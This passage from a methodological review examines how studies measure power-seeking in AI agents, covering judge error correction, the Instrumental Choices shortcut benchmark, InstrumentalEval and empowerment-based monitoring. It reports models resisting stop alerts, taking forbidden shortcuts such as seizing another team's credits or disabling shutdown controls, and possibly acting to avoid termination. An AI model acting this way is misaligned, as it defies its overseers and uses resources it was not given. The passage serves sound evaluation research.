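To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues ran a *positive control*, a test in which the behaviour should appear. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, go beyond its tasks and resist termination. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, and human reviewers agreed.

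So the judge can spot blatant cases, at least in a model of its own kind, but it may miss subtle ones. The paper also lists an average power-seeking score of only 0.093 for the positive control, without explaining how this fits with a detection rate of 100%. The judge may have flagged about one of the ten tasks in each run, and 0.093 may be an average over tasks.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

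Two human annotators reviewed all 51 flagged tasks and decided that 11 were harmless. They also checked a random sample of 51 tasks that the judge had passed, then checked some more, and agreed with the judge every time. Azarm and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge had been right about all 2,749 tasks it passed.

They corrected the raw rate with this formula:

true rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

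- p is the share of tasks that the judge flagged, 51/2,800 = 0.018214.
- q₀ is the judge's *specificity*, the share of harmless tasks that it passed. There were 2,749 + 11 = 2,760 harmless tasks, so q₀ = 2,749/2,760 = 0.996014.
- q₁ is its *sensitivity*, the share of power-seeking tasks that it flagged. Under the assumption, this is 40/40 = 1.

The result is 0.014228 / 0.996014 = 0.0143, or 1.43%.

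This equals the 40 cases the annotators confirmed, out of 2,800. The formula is useful when annotators check only a sample of the flagged cases, but here they checked them all, so subtracting the 11 false alarms from the flagged cases gives the same answer.

The true rate is uncertain because the judge may have missed cases among the tasks it passed. No missed cases were found in 51 of these tasks, which is compatible, at the 95% level, with a miss in up to 5.7% of them. At that limit, the judge would have missed about 157 cases, nearly four times the 40 confirmed ones, and the true rate would be 7%. The additional checks lower this limit, but Azarm and colleagues don't report how many there were. If even 1% of the tasks the judge passed were missed cases, the true rate would be 2.4%.

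The formula also gives corrected rates for each model, ranging from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five between 0.28% and 1.54%. Gemini's rate corresponds to about 22 of its 400 tasks, more than half of all the confirmed cases. But the formula assumes that the judge raises false alarms equally often for every model. Since the annotators reviewed every flagged task, counting the confirmed cases for each model would be safer.

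### What the unmanipulated condition can't show

The condition with neither statement is a control that shows whether a threat or a warning changes the same models' behaviour. It isn't a random-policy baseline, because the models are still trying to do their jobs, so we can't use it to estimate how often an agent with no interest in power would be flagged.

That rate could well be above 2%. The judge looked for actions that the task didn't strictly require, and almost all valid commands chosen at random would fit that description. It was easy to build a random control that always acts validly for Malenfant's game, which has four options, but a Linux terminal accepts an enormous number of commands. A tester could instead collect plausible commands for each situation, perhaps by asking several models, and mark in advance which ones would give the agent more access or resources. If a model's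 unnecessary commands were on the marked list no more often than commands picked at random from the collection, the model would be careless rather than power-seeking.

The number of turns matters here, as it did in the text games. Models were flagged in 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. If each turn carried a 0.3% chance of a flagged action, the rate would be 0.9% for a three-turn task and 5.3% for an 18-turn task. Much of the increase could therefore come from models having more chances to do something wrong.

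Confusion probably accounts for some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate. The model tended to treat the list of upcoming tasks as permission to start them, and it guessed what they involved from their names. In one run, it finished repairing a set of scripts and then produced an unrequested report on a log file. Hiding the list of upcoming tasks would be an easy test of this explanation.

An agent can also score low because it gives up early, which may be the only reason Grok 4 Fast scored low. It usually quit difficult tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition.

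Claude Opus 4.6 behaved differently when threatened with termination. It often checked its pass rate and went back to repair earlier failures, openly stating that its aim was to get above 70%. This could be self-preservation, but it could also be an effort to meet the only target in its instructions. Repeating the test with a harmless consequence, such as archiving the logs of any model below 70%, would help distinguish the two. If Opus still went back to old tasks, the target would be enough to explain its behaviour.

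The models' refusals to stop are also hard to interpret. In some runs, a security alert told the model to abandon its task and included a code mentioned in the original instructions. Opus rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking. Opus argued that the alert was probably an attack because it came as a user message rather than a system message, but the researchers had no way to send Claude models a system message partway through a conversation.

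A cautious administrator might refuse for the same reason. A tester could separate caution from resistance to being stopped by sending equally suspicious messages that offer the model more time or wider access. A cautious model should reject those too, but one that is only resisting being stopped should accept them.

### Changing whether power is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a later benchmark, makes several comparisons of this kind. It gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget was about to run out, and the model could either request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the model could disable the controls that were about to shut down a training run.

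Each task came in eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 trials. The program that ran the tasks checked automatically whether the model had used the shortcut. After correcting two cases by hand, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted 86 uses of the shortcut, or 5.1%. Their reported rates and differences imply these counts:

| Version | Shortcut used, out of 210 |
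|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but with a vague rule | 14 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes and a threat to existence | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions that allowed the shortcut. The models took it 17 times when it was useful and only once when it was useless. If they had taken it by accident, or from a tendency to acquire credits or control for their own sake, they should have taken it about as often in both versions. The comparison tests for accidental shortcut-taking, as a random-policy baseline would, although it isn't one.

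The result suggests that the models mostly used the shortcut as a means to finish the task. Blocking the official procedure similarly raised the count from 4 to 37. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later review of the records supported, the models had tried the official procedure first. With the budget task blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

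In the blocked version, the model has to choose between completing its task and obeying the rule about how to do it. Breaking the rule is worrying whatever the motive, but it partly reflects which instruction the model puts first. In a smaller follow-up with two Gemini models, reminding the models of the rule cut shortcuts from 13 of 18 trials to 4 of 18. Those two models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in the main experiment, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

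The benchmark doesn't compare shortcuts that bring power with shortcuts that don't. A tester could offer two forbidden ways to finish the task, equally quick and easy, only one of which left the model with extra resources or access. A model whose only goal was to finish the task would have no reason to prefer the one that brings power. The tester would have to swap the options' order and wording between trials, in case the model tended to pick the first one.

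### Asking models what they would do

Some tests separate a preference for power itself from seeking power to complete a task. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) measures the first with multiple-choice questions about situations where the model has no task to complete. A separate test gives the model a task for which power could be useful.

The score on the multiple-choice test is the share of questions on which the model picks the power-seeking answer. If one of four answers is power-seeking, a model choosing at random would score 0.25 on average, so a score of 0.2 would show no preference for power. The answers also need to be in random order, because some of the models that Seror tested picked "Option 1" every time. The test measures only a model's stated choices, so even a score well above chance doesn't show that it would act on them.

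Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. Each time they used the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a test of reasoning about things like avoiding shutdown or copying oneself. GPT-4o, acting as judge, flagged 25.0% of the answers at the first stage, before any reinforcement learning, and 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. By the end of training, the figure had dropped to 11.8%.

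These comparisons show how the answers changed, but not how many a judge would flag by chance. The peak is especially uncertain because Gemini 2.0 Flash, judging the same answers, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55.3% of them. GPT-4o flagged 46.1% of those answers, so the two judges would agree on between 46% and 54% even if their verdicts were unrelated, however many Gemini flagged.

The final drop is better supported. Compared with the first stage, 13 answers were no longer flagged and 3 were newly flagged. The two judges agreed on 88.2% of the final answers, compared with the 79% expected if both had flagged 11.8% at random. But Alparslan and colleagues limited every answer to 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason for longer, so the final model may have run out of tokens before reaching a plan. Scoring only the finished answers would test this.

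### Measuring influence with empowerment

The tests so far rely on people or language models to decide what counts as power. *Empowerment* instead measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. It uses *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an observer who already knows the present state, empowerment is how much learning the agent's action reduces uncertainty about a later state.

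In the original definition, empowerment is the most information that any way of choosing actions could transmit. So, like POWER, it is a property of the state rather than the agent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) instead uses *effective empowerment*, which depends on the actions the agent actually takes.

In the four-ending example, we can take the ending as the later state. An agent acting at random has 1 bit of effective empowerment at the start, because its first move reveals whether it will finish at L. It has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, at the second choice, and 0 at L. An agent that always goes to R2 has 0 bits everywhere, because the observer already knows what it will do and learns nothing from seeing its action.

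An agent that always reaches its goal can still have fewer bits at the start than the random agent. If its goal in each run is a randomly chosen ending, it goes right three times in four, which gives it 0.81 bits.

Longer tasks favour the competent agent over the random one. If a competent agent has to walk to a randomly chosen end of a long corridor, its first step reveals where it will finish, so its empowerment is 1 bit. A random walker's first step in the same corridor reveals almost nothing about where it will finish. Empowerment can therefore measure whether an agent follows through on what it starts, but the tester has to calculate the random agent's score for each environment.

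### Estimating empowerment from text

Counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work well with language models, because there are so many ways to describe the same state. Song and colleagues developed a method called EELMA to get around this:

1. Record many runs, and from each take an observation, the agent's next action, and an observation from later in the run.
2. Use a language model to turn each piece of text into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state get similar numbers.
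3. Train one network to pick out the true later observation from a set of others, given only the present observation.
4. Train another to do the same when it is also given the action.
5. Subtract the first network's score for the true later observation from the second's, and average the differences.

If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to pick out, the action had a lot of influence.

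Song and colleagues could also calculate empowerment directly in small grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct values. Empowerment rose and fell with performance. When the prompt no longer asked the agents to reason before acting, their empowerment in one grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and they collected less reward.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If rewards are drawn at random and the agent pursues them fairly rationally, empowerment sets a lower limit on its average reward. High empowerment in such an agent is therefore a sign of general ability.

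The evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. In WebArena, a set of imitation websites, empowerment was strongly correlated with reward on three sites but not on a fourth, where the tasks also required reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. If empowerment and reward were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about 13% of the time.

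Incompetence can also raise an agent's empowerment score. In a shop customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages that depended on the commands. These models therefore had higher empowerment than a larger model that did the job slightly better. Comparing agents with one that chose valid commands at random would show how much of any score came from variety alone.

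Song and colleagues suggest that empowerment could help monitors notice when an agent gains access to something important. They removed the automatic login from one of the websites, so the agent had to find a username and password first. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects errors in the estimate.)

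The method picked out the login without anyone labelling it as important, which would be useful for monitoring. But GPT-4o needed to log in to do its task, and its instructions gave the location of the passwords. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent seeks power.

The same applies to Qwen2.5-32B, which left the imitation version of Reddit in 43 of 106 runs, most often for the real site. Leaving raised its empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. It seems to have confused the two sites, which a tester could check by giving the imitation a different name.

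A tester could check whether an agent wants access for its own sake by offering it two logins that work equally well for the task, one of which also opens the rest of the system. The tester could use empowerment to identify which login gives more control. Over many trials, with the order and names of the logins shuffled, the tester would then check whether the agent chooses that login more than half the time, the rate expected by chance.
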